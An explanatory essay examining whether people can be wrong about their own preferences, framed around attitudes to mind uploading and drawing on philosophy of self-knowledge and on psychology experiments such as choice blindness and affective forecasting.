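# Can people be mistaken about their own preferences, including a preference for carbon over silicon minds?

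## What is a preference, and what is the dispute about silicon and carbon?

Mind uploading, also called whole brain emulation, means running a person's mind on a computer by reproducing the working of their brain. Nobody can do it to a human being yet, but plenty of people already know, or think they know, whether they would want it. Some refuse outright, and some of them say this is because they want minds to consist of living tissue rather than silicon chips. Others say they would sign up at once. People don't usually argue with statements of taste, but if someone can be wrong about their own preferences, then "I would never upload" and "I would upload tomorrow" might each be false.

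A short 2024 exchange on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, covers most of the dispute. Rob Bensinger, who worked in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit focused on the dangers of advanced AI, had posted an essay called "When is a mind me?". It argued that someone who steps into a teleporter, or uploads their mind to a computer, should expect to wake up on the other side. A commenter objected that people are free to define "I" however they want in their values. On that view, if someone's values limit "I" to a carbon brain, there is nothing further to argue about.

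"Sort of!" Bensinger replied. He said no law of nature stops anyone from using "I" in an odd way, or from redefining "table" to mean "penguin". He also granted that some possible minds have strict preferences about whether their brains are silicon or carbon. But he denied that humans alive today have complete control over their preferences, or that their beliefs about those preferences can never be mistaken.

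He thinks people who fear teleporters mostly picture themselves as a "Cartesian Ghost", an observer who watches experiences from outside the universe and might fail to follow the body to its new location. That is a mistake about the self, and he did not accuse these people of misreading their own preferences. He added in a parenthesis that giving up this picture would also change which states of the world such a person prefers.

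A commenter replied, roughly, that it could be both. Someone might well accept uploading after they stop believing in the ghost. But reminding the same person that continuity of experience is only a description of a physical situation, one that no one is obliged to value, might lead them to value carbon instead. The commenter wrote that it is bad to be wrong about ghosts, and also bad to think you have no choice about how you value experience.

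Four claims are in play here, and they are easy to run together:

- People may define words, including "I", as they please.
- Among possible minds there are some with almost any values, including a strict preference for carbon.
- People control what they value.
- People are right about what they value.

People can define "I" as they like, but doing so changes very little about what they want or fear. Suppose a woman announces that "I" will refer only to her living brain. By her definition, no upload is "I", but she dreads the scanner no more or less than before. Bensinger made a similar point elsewhere in the thread. He said that people who refuse to upload typically expect their stream of consciousness to end in oblivion, rather than expecting it to continue and declining to call the later part "me". His evidence was thin, since he had asked only one friend, who had no background in philosophy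 and whose answers fitted. But the commenter had written "in your values", which on a fair reading is a claim about what a person may choose to care about, and the definition of a word doesn't settle that either way.

The claim about possible minds is related to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The claim establishes that a mind could want carbon and nothing else, but not that any particular human does.

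Control over a preference is also different from accuracy about it. A smoker can know that he wants a cigarette and be unable to stop wanting it. Someone else might have considerable power to reshape her tastes and still describe them badly. Bensinger denies only that people have complete control and perfect accuracy, which hardly anyone would claim, so the commenter can agree and still insist that people have some say in their preferences. We can't yet infer from this whether a particular person who refuses to upload, or a particular enthusiast, is mistaken. The commenter's better point is that correcting a false belief may well change a preference but doesn't by itself determine what the new preference will be.

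### Choice, feeling and judgement

People can be wrong about a preference only if there is a fact about what they prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". The comparison with Y makes this more than liking X, and because the evaluation is A's, it also differs from the claim that X simply is better.

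There is more disagreement about what the ranking consists in. In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2012) distinguishes four things that English speakers mean by "preference". His dog prefers ground beef to dry food because it enjoys the beef more. Margaret Thatcher preferred one policy to another because she judged it superior, regardless of what she enjoyed. A waiter who asks whether Jill would prefer the soup or the salad only wants to know which she is choosing. The fourth sense is favouring, as when employers give preference to a group in hiring. It can be set aside here because it implies nothing about what anybody likes or judges better.

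That leaves choice, feeling and judgement. Feeling has to include a little more than Hausman's enjoyment, since people can crave things they no longer enjoy. People also keep their preferences while asleep, so philosophers speak of a disposition to choose rather than what a person is doing at the moment. In Robert Stalnaker's version, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The condition about beliefs explains how a traveller who boards the wrong train by mistake can still want to go to Leeds. Similarly, a man who refuses to upload his mind because he thinks the result would be a mindless replica has not yet shown any disposition to favour carbon as such.

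Usually the three go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of desire gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make herself a cup, feels the urge for one when she has none, keeps thinking about it, and judges that tea is a good idea.

Nora is in a friend's kitchen at ten at night, craving tea. She judges that water would be best, because tea keeps her awake. But the friend has already poured two cups of coffee, and Nora takes one to avoid a fuss. She preferred tea if a preference is a feeling, water if it is a judgement, and coffee if it is a choice. If she says "I'd have preferred water", she is right about her judgement, but anyone who thinks she is describing her craving will be misled. Some apparent errors about preference are probably just true reports that the listener takes in a different sense.

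The coffee example also shows why it is risky to infer preferences from choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest, Erna, who politely declines the last piece of fruit in the basket, an apple, but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Her taste in apples is the same in both cases, but taking the apple is rude when it is the only fruit left. A refusal to upload similarly combines several considerations, including the material, the risk of the operation, the family's reaction, and perhaps distrust of whoever owns the computer.

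When people say they would "never" upload, they seem mostly to be making what Hausman calls a total judgement, one that takes in every consideration the person thinks relevant. He notes that such judgements demand more thought than comparing enjoyments and leave more room for mistakes. They can also differ from what the person feels. Someone may be convinced that uploading works and still dread the scanner, or think it wrong to leave the body behind and still feel a strong desire to outlive it.

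Nobody can offer uploading, so researchers can't observe people choosing or refusing it and can only ask them about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to treat the answers. They can count as more behaviour, like picking up a cup, or as introspective reports, in which people describe the contents of their own minds. Only a report can be false, though behaviour can be inconsistent with later behaviour. Asking whether someone is mistaken about wanting to stay carbon-based therefore assumes that their answer is at least partly a report. Some economists would object that preferences are only patterns in what people choose, with no inner state behind them. But people can mispredict their own choices, so they can be mistaken about their preferences even under this definition.

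It seems best, then, to think of a preference as a ranking that ordinarily shows in a person's choices, feelings and judgements together, and to distinguish that ranking from what the person believes or says it is.

### Basic and derived preferences

A derived preference, which many writers call "instrumental", is one that a person holds because they believe its object leads to, or amounts to, something else they want. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she may well lose the preference too. A basic preference is for something for its own sake, and is usually called "terminal", "final" or "intrinsic". Her wish not to have toothache is presumably basic.

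The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a simple model of how a change of belief moves a preference. The value of a prospect is the average of the values of all the ways the world might be if the prospect came true, each weighted by its probability. Learning something changes the weights and leaves the values alone. For uploading, let *p* be the probability a person gives to surviving, conscious, as the upload. Then

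value of uploading = *p* × (value of surviving as an upload) + (1 − *p*) × (value of not surviving).

Suppose Ann values surviving as an upload at 100, not surviving at 0, and continuing in her biological body at 60. She refuses to upload whenever *p* is below 0.6 and accepts whenever it is above. Her refusal is derived from her doubt that uploading works, so a good enough argument about consciousness would reverse it. Beth's values are the same, except that she puts surviving as an upload at 40 because the upload would be silicon. Uploading is never worth more than 40 to her, so she refuses even when she is certain that it works. If asked today, while both doubt the technology, Ann and Beth would give the same answer in the same words.

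Beth's preference is independent of *p*, but that doesn't prove that it's basic. Her 40 might rest on some other belief, such as the belief that an upload's survival would depend on whoever paid for the electricity.

There are also two ways a preference can depend on a belief. The toothpaste buyer thinks her choice makes a good result more likely. Someone hoping to win a trip to Florida cares about the weather there, although winning has no effect on it. Beliefs about whether silicon can support experience are more like the Florida case. A person's wish to upload depends heavily on whether they believe silicon can be conscious, but choosing to upload doesn't affect whether it can.

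Followers of David Hume hold that nobody can criticise a basic preference as mistaken unless it clashes with the person's other preferences. A derived preference can be criticised, but arguably the mistake is then in the belief behind it, not in the preference itself. Bensinger's diagnosis of teleporter fear is a criticism of this kind, but it leaves out another sort of mistake. Ann might sincerely think that her preference is like Beth's. She would then have a false belief about her own preference, in addition to any false belief about computers.

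### Substrate and the two kinds of uploading

A mind's "substrate" is the physical material in which it runs. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) applies the word to neurons, silicon and anything else that could carry the same organisation. "Carbon" in these debates is loose shorthand for living tissue. For example, a processor built out of carbon nanotubes would probably satisfy few of the people who say they want to stay carbon.

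Most discussion of uploading concerns two imagined methods. In scan-and-copy uploading, technicians preserve the brain, cut it into thin layers, record the neurons and their connections in each layer, and run a working model built from the data. The usual version destroys the original brain. In gradual replacement, as Chalmers describes it, tiny devices enter the living brain and each attaches to one neuron. The device learns to imitate that neuron's behaviour and then takes its place, and the process repeats until no biological neurons remain.

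Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, dispute the popular intuition that gradual replacement preserves the person while scan-and-copy kills them and leaves a duplicate. They stipulate that both procedures produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. Whether or not their argument succeeds, this stipulation helps separate preferences about material from preferences about procedure. Someone who would accept gradual replacement but refuse scan-and-copy is willing to become silicon, so they object to the procedure, or to dying during it, rather than to the material.

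The teleporter destroys a body and builds another from the same kind of matter. The traveller is carbon before and after, so fear of the teleporter can't be a preference for carbon over silicon. The refusal closest to a preference about substrate comes from a person who turns down gradual replacement while granting that it would leave them conscious, alive and still themselves.

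## In what ways can a person be wrong about what they prefer?

Someone who grants that gradual replacement would work but still turns it down, seemingly just because they want to stay made of flesh, might be mistaken. People who say "you don't really want that" can have at least four errors in mind, some of which aren't about a preference.

### Four errors

People are sometimes wrong about what they prefer now. Daniel, a character in Sartre's novel *The Age of Reason*, is fond of his cats but decides to drown them in the Seine to prove that he isn't sentimental. At the water's edge, he can't do it. Webber (2016), in *Knowing One's Own Desires*, reads this as a failure of self-knowledge, because Daniel had overlooked how strongly he wanted to keep looking after the cats. He may have been right that he wanted to be rid of them, but he was wrong about which desire was stronger, and so about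 what he preferred.

People also mispredict what they will like or want. *Knowing What One Wants* (Lawlor, 2009) describes a young mother, Katherine, who is watching her son sleep when the words "have another" come into her head. She starts to wonder whether she wants a second child. *Affective Forecasting and Substantial Self-Knowledge* (Tooming and Miyazono, 2023) continues the story. Katherine decides that having a second child matters to her and has a daughter. She then feels disappointed and torn, and catches herself muttering that this isn't what she wanted.

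A preference for a means can also rest on a false belief, like that of the traveller who boards the wrong train for Leeds.

Finally, people can think a preference is basic when it is derived from another. Marcus, in *Knowing what you Want*, imagines Issa, who feels listless and goes to the freezer because ice cream has cured this mood before. If she only wants to end the mood, a pill that ended it would satisfy her completely. If she wants ice cream for its own sake, a pill could only remove the desire. Suppose the pill would have suited her just as well, but she says she wants ice cream for its own sake. She does want ice cream, but she is wrong about what kind of want it is. Craciun (2024), in *What is the role of affective forecasting in knowing what we value?*, similarly asks whether you value philosophy or are just doing it for the money.

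Daniel and Issa are both wrong about their own preferences, but the traveller knows which train he prefers and is mistaken only about where it goes. One could argue that his "real" preference is the one he would have if he knew the route, but that wouldn't change how well he knows the preference he has.

Marcus imagines someone who longs for an affair with a film star, has one, and is miserable. He thinks it would be more accurate for this person to say "I thought I wanted it, but I didn't" than "I wanted it, and it was a mistake." He argues that someone wondering whether they want a strong drink is trying to find something out, so settling on an answer doesn't make it correct. They could still be wrong as they walk to the bar. On his account, to desire something in this way is to take pleasure in imagining it, and the person knows what they want only if the real thing brings the pleasure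 they imagined.

This seems to go too far. The person may have schemed and daydreamed about the affair for months, so it would be odd to say they never wanted it. Marcus does allow a secondary sense in which they did, and he limits his claim to desires connected with pleasure. When he divides the bacon equally between his children, he wants an even split because it is fair, and failing to enjoy it would hardly show that he didn't want it. Similarly, suppose someone refuses to upload because they think it wrong to abandon the body. If technicians scanned them anyway and the upload enjoyed itself, that wouldn't show that the person had wanted to upload all along.

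Tooming and Miyazono are more cautious. They think that valuing something includes a disposition to have certain feelings about it, so Katherine's disappointment is a reason to doubt that she ever valued having another child. But it doesn't prove that she didn't, because she might have valued it and then changed after months without sleep. She was wrong about her earlier preference only if the disappointment reveals dispositions she already had; otherwise, she was wrong about the future. Uploading would presumably change people far more than a baby does, so an upload who says "I should have done this years ago" would be poor evidence of what the original person wanted years ago.

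### An argument that people can be wrong

The general case for fallibility has three premises:

1. A preference is a disposition that shows itself across many situations.
2. People form their beliefs about a preference from a few cues.
3. The preference and the belief about it are distinct states.

So a person's belief about what they prefer can differ from the preference itself. The claim that the two states are distinct is enough to show this, since one can presumably exist without the other. The claims about dispositions and cues explain why we should expect errors to be fairly common.

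In at least some cases, people are clearly wrong about their own attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) gives the example of Kate, who believes her therapist when he tells her that she distrusts her mother, though in fact she trusts her. A persuasive friend could presumably give someone a similarly false belief about whether they want to live in a computer. But Kate is relying on another person's word. Philosophers who think people have special authority about their own minds usually mean beliefs reached in some distinctively first-personal way, so her case does little to refute their view.

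If a preference is a disposition, a preference for carbon consists in what a person would choose, feel and judge when faced with offers that nobody has ever received, such as gradual replacement at forty, a scan on their deathbed, or an invitation from a spouse who has already uploaded.

Peterson (2017), in *A Puzzle about Desire*, disputes this premise. He points out that three plausible claims can't all be true:

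- All desires are dispositions.
- People have privileged access to some of their desires, meaning very secure knowledge that they reach by a method nobody else could use.
- Nobody has privileged access to a disposition.

The reason for the last claim is that knowing a disposition means knowing what you would do if conditions were different. It seems you would have to work that out from your past behaviour, which other people can do too. But a man whose car breaks down in the Nevada desert, and who walks until his water runs out, surely knows in a way nobody else does that he wants water. Peterson concludes that not all desires are dispositions, and that people know some desires through a feeling of attraction.

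He may well be right about thirst. But a preference about uploading outlasts any one feeling, and it covers situations the person has never been in. A person could be certain that the idea of a silicon brain repels them now and still have a lot to learn about how they would rank the options at eighty.

A defender of authority could also define preference more narrowly. The encyclopedia reports Declan Smithies's proposal that to believe something is to be disposed to judge it true when you consciously consider it. If, similarly, to prefer carbon is just to be disposed to judge it preferable when you consider the question, then you could find out what you prefer by asking yourself. But this definition covers only judgements. Daniel presumably knew his own judgement about the cats, but he was surprised by how he felt and what he did.

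People sometimes infer what they want from a few ambiguous cues. In Lawlor's example, Katherine lingers over the memory of holding a newborn while she puts away clothes that her son has outgrown, and feels something like envy when an acquaintance announces a pregnancy. She tries saying "I want another child" to see whether it seems right. But she may notice that the child she imagines is always just like her son, and conclude that she really wants to have him all over again. Some wants don't seem to require cues. Lawlor grants that people with flu just know that they want to feel better.

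Lawlor mentions two signs that someone has identified a desire correctly. The desire explains what they keep imagining, and once they accept that they have it, their thoughts change, for instance from "do I want this?" to "how might we?". She doesn't think either is conclusive. Some people are so anxious to settle the question that they cling to the first answer they think of and try to live by it.

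Tooming and Miyazono think the cues are inadequate for another reason. Katherine's imaginings are evidence of her current state of mind, but to know whether she values something, she needs to know how she would feel about it in many circumstances. People are often bad at forecasting their feelings. Craciun denies that such forecasts are necessary and thinks the difficulty comes more from people's theories about what valuing involves. For example, someone might assume that anyone who loves life must want as much of it as possible, and infer that he wants to be uploaded. Both explanations could be true, since a person can have too few cues and also misread the ones they have.

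Philosophers who defend first-person authority tend to question whether a person's preference is distinct from their belief about it. The answer depends on how people come to know what they want.

### How do people know what they want?

One old answer is that people learn what they prefer by observing their own minds. John Locke thought they had an "internal sense" for this, and the twentieth-century philosopher David Armstrong compared it to a scanner that takes in mental states and produces beliefs about them. On this account, a desire is distinct from the belief it causes, and errors are always possible because any causal mechanism can fail. Errors might still be rare if the scanner is reliable, but if Katherine's were, she wouldn't have to puzzle over pangs of envy. A related view is that people are directly acquainted with their own experiences, without a mechanism that could fail. That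 would make knowledge of a present craving very secure, but an attitude to uploading is mostly not a present experience.

Another answer is that people look outwards. The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that if someone asks whether you believe there will be a third world war, you think about the world, not your own mind. This is called the transparency method, because people look "through" the attitude to what it is about. Byrne's *Knowing What I Want* extends the method to desire. If a friend asks Byrne whether he wants to go to the Indian restaurant, he thinks about the food, the décor and the distance.

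He first tries the rule that if something is the best option, you should believe you want to do it. This fails because he might also want to go to the sushi bar, even though the Indian restaurant is better. Or he might dislike both cuisines and his companion, and go only because the companion would otherwise refuse to publish his poetry. The Indian restaurant is then the best option, but he doesn't want to go. So he replaces "best" with "desirable": if something is a desirable option, you should believe you want to do it.

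The rule for desire can fail more easily than the equivalent rule for belief, since someone who reasons "it's raining, so I believe it's raining" does believe that it's raining. In Byrne's example, he is lying on the sofa, miserable. He knows that a bike ride by the river would be pleasant and would cheer him up, but he has no wish to go. He therefore calls the rule only "practically" self-verifying, meaning that it usually gives true answers because people tend to want what they think desirable.

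A person can wrongly infer that he wants something because he judges it to be good. He can correct this mistake if he is free to act and notices that he doesn't. For example, a man on a sofa with his bicycle nearby may see nothing good about staying where he is, but conclude that he doesn't want to go for a ride because he isn't going. People who think about uploading can't correct themselves this way. A man might judge that a thousand years of digital life would be splendid and infer that he wants it, but he can't test that inference because uploading isn't available.

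Byrne says his paper is about desire, not preference. The obvious extension of his rule to preference would be "If X is more desirable than Y, believe that you prefer X." This would probably be less reliable than the original. A person could be right that they want both the sushi and the curry, but wrong about which they want more.

Richard Moran's version of transparency gives the person a more active part. As Lawlor explains it, a rational person who wonders whether she wants something asks whether she should want it, and makes up her mind by looking at the reasons. She then knows what she wants because she has just formed or endorsed the desire. If she learns from a therapist that she has a desire for revenge, and sees no reason for it, Moran would say that she is estranged from the desire and doesn't know it in the ordinary way. On this view, people fail to know their desires in the ordinary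 way because they haven't made up their minds.

Webber objects that people's desires often don't match their judgments about what is desirable. People decide that it would be good to cycle to work and still want to drive. Moran himself accepts that someone can want to do something precisely because it is trivial and disgusting. Taking "desirable" to mean "attractive to me" doesn't solve the problem, because to judge whether a new job is attractive to me, I have to know how much I want the things it offers, so I need some other way of knowing my desires. Webber thinks, following Sartre, that people can attend to how things strike them. An alarm clock, for example, can sound like a demand to get up when you want to be at work on time. Daniel could have noticed how appealing he found his cats, but he was concentrating on proving a point.

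People who answer a question about their preferences by weighing reasons may form a new preference instead of discovering an existing one. Their answer could then be true when they give it but wrong about what they preferred before they were asked.

A third group of philosophers thinks that people infer what they want from evidence. In *What Do You Really Want?* (The Philosophers' Magazine), Quassim Cassam points out that you may want a gin and tonic even when you have a good reason not to, such as your doctor's advice to drink less, so you can't tell what you want by asking what you ought to want. He suggests that you picture the drink, or remember last night's, and infer from your feelings that you want one, so quickly that you barely notice. Marcel, the narrator of Proust's novel, is convinced that he no longer loves Albertine, but when he hears that she has gone, he infers from his anguish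 that he still does. Evidence can mislead, so on this account errors are ordinary, as when the gin and tonic arrives and you realise that you wanted something else.

Drawing largely on psychological experiments, Carruthers (2011) argues in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* that people understand their own attitudes with the same mental faculty they use to understand other people's. The only difference is that they have some extra evidence about themselves, such as their inner speech and mental images.

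If we know our own minds by interpreting ourselves, Carruthers has an explanation for why it feels as though we just know. He thinks the faculty we use to interpret minds follows two simple rules: if someone thinks they are in a mental state, they are in it, and if they think they aren't, they aren't. These rules are useful shortcuts for understanding other people. But when we apply them to ourselves they leave no room for a mistake, so we accept our first interpretation without noticing that it is one. If he is right, feeling certain that you would never upload your mind is weak evidence that you wouldn't, because you would feel much the same if you had misread yourself.

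A commenter on Carruthers's essay replied that the traditional view allows for mistakes. The view is that people know their own thoughts better than other people's, so to refute it Carruthers would have to show that people make just as many mistakes about their own thoughts as about others'. This is a fair point, but the argument for fallibility requires only that people sometimes rely on inference to know their own thoughts and that the inference is sometimes wrong.

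On the self-constitution view, the belief helps to create the preference. Lawlor attributes such a view to Charles Taylor, who thinks that how we understand our emotions partly makes them what they are, and that our desires are closely connected to our emotions. Suppose a student feels vaguely unhappy and comes to think of the feeling as homesickness. Her wish to go home may then become much more definite. If this is how preferences work, the belief and the preference aren't entirely distinct, and the third premise is false as it stands.

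Taylor thinks that adopting a self-description can make it true only if the person "see-feels" that it is right, so some descriptions stay false even after people adopt them. Lawlor's main objection is that searching for a desire doesn't feel like creating one. Katherine feels that she already does or doesn't want another child, and that it's important to find out which. A defender of Taylor could answer that this is only how it seems to her. Taylor and Lawlor are probably each right about some cases. Many people have only half-formed preferences about uploading. "I'm someone who will die in the body I was born in" may start as a guess and become true as the person argues for it and plans around it. But saying it now can't guarantee what they would feel thirty years later if a doctor offered to upload them.

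### How strong is first-person authority?

Byrne imagines an office worker, Jim, who believes that he wants a cup of tea and that his colleague Pam wants coffee. Pam normally has coffee at this time and is heading for the kitchen, but in fact she has already had her coffee and wants a chocolate biscuit. We would nearly always take Jim's word about the tea, but his claim about Pam is open to doubt. Byrne thinks Jim's authority about the tea rests on more than politeness, because Jim then drinks it and looks pleased.

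But suppose Jim also believes he wants to be chief executive of the company, or to stay single forever. Byrne says it wouldn't be particularly unusual to question whether he really does.

Several philosophers have tried to explain why we defer to Jim about the tea, and their explanations are stronger together. Sydney Shoemaker argues that a rational creature with ordinary desires and the concept of desire couldn't be blind to its desires. If it wants tea, it will say yes to "Shall I give you some tea?", so it can also say yes to "Do you want tea?". Dorit Bar-On argues that "I want some water" can come straight from the thirst, as a wince comes from pain, without an intervening judgement that might be mistaken. Victoria McGeer adds that when people say what they want, they commit themselves to acting accordingly, and they can make what they said come true.

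On this combined view, Jim's statement "I want tea" comes from the desire itself or from his making up his mind, and he then acts to match. It isn't a hypothesis about his mind that a cleverer observer might improve on, so we should believe him unless something has gone wrong. This is a good argument, and it doesn't require Jim to be infallible.

It works much less well for becoming chief executive, or for uploading. Lawlor imagines someone asking Katherine, "Shall I give you another child?" Katherine is rational and understands the question, but she still doesn't know the answer. "I would never upload" is a claim about a whole lifetime of possible offers, rather than an immediate reaction like a wince. People also get few chances to make it true by their actions, or to show by their evident satisfaction that they were right. Marcus thinks that in ordinary cases people know their desires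 without inferring them from evidence, but still says that being wrong about what you want is common and needn't involve anything pathological. To be wrong about your own beliefs, Marcus says, you have to be repressing something.

People have even less authority about why they want something. Whether a preference is basic depends on what would happen to it if the person's beliefs changed, and Shoemaker's, Bar-On's and McGeer's arguments give no reason to think that people can tell this just by having the preference. So Ann, the doubter, can be right that she doesn't want to upload and still wrongly believe that she shares Beth's objection to silicon. Similarly, an enthusiast could believe that he wants to be digital for its own sake, but lose interest if someone offered him a biological body that never aged.

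None of this makes other people authorities on what Ann prefers. A friend may be confident that Ann would secretly love to be uploaded, just as Jim was confident about Pam's coffee, but the friend has fewer cues than Ann does and has never seen her face a real offer either. To doubt Ann's account of herself, the friend needs evidence about Ann in particular. For example, Ann might say that she refuses only because the procedure is unreliable, then keep refusing for a new reason once she is convinced that it works.

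## What do experiments show about errors in knowing one's preferences?

If Ann keeps refusing to upload after each of her reasons no longer holds, her friends may suspect that those reasons had little to do with her refusal. Psychologists have tested similar suspicions since the 1970s, usually with more ordinary things, such as stockings, photographs and small bets. Their experiments have certainly found mistakes, but it is harder to tell whether people were mistaken about what they preferred, why they preferred it, or how they would feel later.

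### Do people know why they chose?

In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described an experiment in which 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the interviewer asked why, nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewer suggested it might have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it. Another 378 people, who compared four different nightgowns, also favoured the right-hand end.

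These shoppers were mistaken about what had caused their choice, but perhaps not about their preferences. They presumably had no preference among identical stockings until someone asked them to choose the best pair. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the stocking study have misidentified what introspection is supposed to be about. This argument has some merit, since a woman can know that she wants the right-hand pair without knowing what made her want it.

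Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments is more worrying for people who explain why they refuse to upload. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him being rigid and distrustful. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students who saw the cold version said that his accent and mannerisms had made them like him less, when in fact their dislike of him had made them dislike his accent.

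Someone who says "I don't want to upload because silicon is cold and dead" might have cause and effect backwards too. Silicon may seem cold and dead to them because they dread uploading. They would then be right that they don't want to upload but wrong to think the material is the reason.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no access to the mental processes behind their choices, and explain those choices using general theories about why anyone would make them. They admitted to picking situations where they expected people to go wrong, but said they had been bad at it, because most of the influences they expected to matter made no difference. Even so, we can't learn how common these errors are from a series of small studies designed to find them.

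Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran a fairer test on 1,144 people across five studies. In the main task, participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, each described by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers estimated the true weights by fitting mathematical models to each person's choices. In two studies of homes, the average correlations between a person's reported and estimated weights were 0.80 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. For films, the average was 0.57. Around half of the people choosing homes had looked at only one feature, which makes a high correlation easy to get, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82.

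People could have reported their weights accurately by watching their own choices and drawing conclusions, rather than by looking inward. To test this, the researchers paid observers to work out the weights from each person's choices, and the observers were less accurate than the people who had made them. Participants also did better than a sample of decision scientists had expected. But they were much less accurate about how they had turned the weights into a choice, such as whether they had taken a shortcut or added everything up, than about the weights themselves.

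I think both sets of results are believable, because the tasks were so different.

Participants in the housing study had the relevant features written in front of them, made a hundred similar choices, and reported on them immediately afterward. The stocking buyers made one choice, influenced by something nobody would count as a reason. People considering uploading can probably report that they care more about surviving than about the cost, but they are less likely to notice that a film about a trapped digital mind put them off uploading.

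Asking people for reasons can also make their reports of their preferences less accurate. Wilson and colleagues had participants rate how interesting they found some puzzles, and told one group to write down their reasons first. That group's ratings were much worse at predicting how long they then played with each puzzle. One explanation is that people talk themselves into whatever attitude their most presentable reasons support. A person who has argued about uploading for years may therefore have a poor idea of how they feel about it, even if their arguments are excellent.

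### Choice blindness

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but in three of the 15 trials used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment ended. In their explanations, some people praised features that only the rejected face had.

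The researchers called this "choice blindness". They also compared the reasons people gave for their real choices with the reasons they gave for the swapped ones. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* notes that the two sets didn't differ significantly in features such as certainty, emotion and detail. This suggests that people might also be improvising when they explain choices they did make.

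In a 2012 study, Hall, Johansson and a colleague moved from strangers' faces to moral opinions, which people tend to care about more. They had 160 people fill in a survey about moral questions, and a trick page then reversed the meaning of two of the statements each person had answered. For example, someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale would appear to have agreed that it should be permitted. When the researchers asked participants to discuss their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once.

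The group then tested political views shortly before a Swedish general election by secretly altering voters' answers on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. The voters noticed no more than 22% of the alterations, and 92% accepted a summary score that put them in the wrong coalition. Almost half said afterwards that they would consider switching coalitions, though considering a switch takes far less commitment than voting for the other side.

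Other laboratories have also found choice blindness. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports a computerised version of the experiment in Singapore, where people detected 16.9% of swaps at the time, close to the 13% in the original study. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists replications involving consumer products, moral decisions and reports of symptoms.

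But all of these detection rates depend on people speaking up. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many participants notice the swap and keep quiet. They asked 41 people to each choose the more beautiful of two colour photographs 30 times, and eight times the computer displayed the photograph they had rejected as their choice. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps. The researchers then explained the trick, gave participants a sheet with all 30 pairs, and asked which ones the computer had swapped. Participants identified 83% of the swaps they had not objected to, with few false alarms.

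Ten of the 41 never objected during the experiment. Nine of those ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Others had assumed they had pressed the wrong key. Participants' pupils, which tend to widen when people are surprised, widened more for swapped pictures than for correct ones, whether or not the person objected.

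When Grassi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23 people and black-and-white faces, the results were less clear. People objected to 60% of the swaps but later identified only 29% of the ones they had let pass. Their pupils had also widened at the swaps they let pass. They may have noticed these swaps and then forgotten them, since strangers' faces are hard to remember, or their pupils may have responded to something that never reached awareness. Grassi and colleagues favour the view that people noticed, but their evidence for it is much stronger for the colour photographs than for the faces.

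The early studies therefore probably overstated how blind people are, though they probably weren't entirely wrong. Participants can easily blame the computer for a wrong picture on a screen, but a photograph handed to them by an experimenter is more persuasive, and accusing the experimenter of cheating would be awkward.

People also object more often when they were confident in their choice. Several of the participants who let a swap pass said they had found the pictures about equally good, and one called it a "50:50 decision". In other studies that Grassi and colleagues review, children noticed about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate, and people caught almost every altered answer about their own misbehaviour, such as cheating in exams. The title of the study of adolescents and children states a contrary result, so the evidence on personal relevance is mixed. Still, a woman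 who has told her family for twenty years that she will never upload would presumably notice if a researcher handed back her survey with "yes" ticked, while someone who ticked "no" without much thought might well start explaining why he had ticked "yes".

### Predicting how things will feel

Even someone with a firm view about uploading has to guess what it would be like. Psychologists call predictions of one's own feelings "affective forecasts". In a 1998 study, Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and their colleagues asked young academics how happy they would be in the years after being granted or denied tenure, a permanent university post. The academics expected the decision to affect their happiness for several years. But those who had recently been denied tenure weren't significantly less happy than those who had received it.

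Gilbert and Wilson call this overestimation the "impact bias". They think people underestimate how well they can come to terms with bad news, and imagine the event without the rest of their lives around it. Someone who had been uploaded would presumably also have much in their life besides being an upload.

The errors are often modest. In an experiment in *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, 42 people predicted how they would feel if their offer in an allocation task succeeded. Their average prediction was 7.05, but when it did succeed, their average rating was 6.35. They also expected a bad outcome to feel about half a point worse than it did. They correctly predicted which outcome would feel good and which would feel bad. *Do We Know What We Enjoy?* describes this as the usual pattern: people can generally predict whether they will enjoy sushi, but they overestimate how strong and long-lasting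 their feelings will be.

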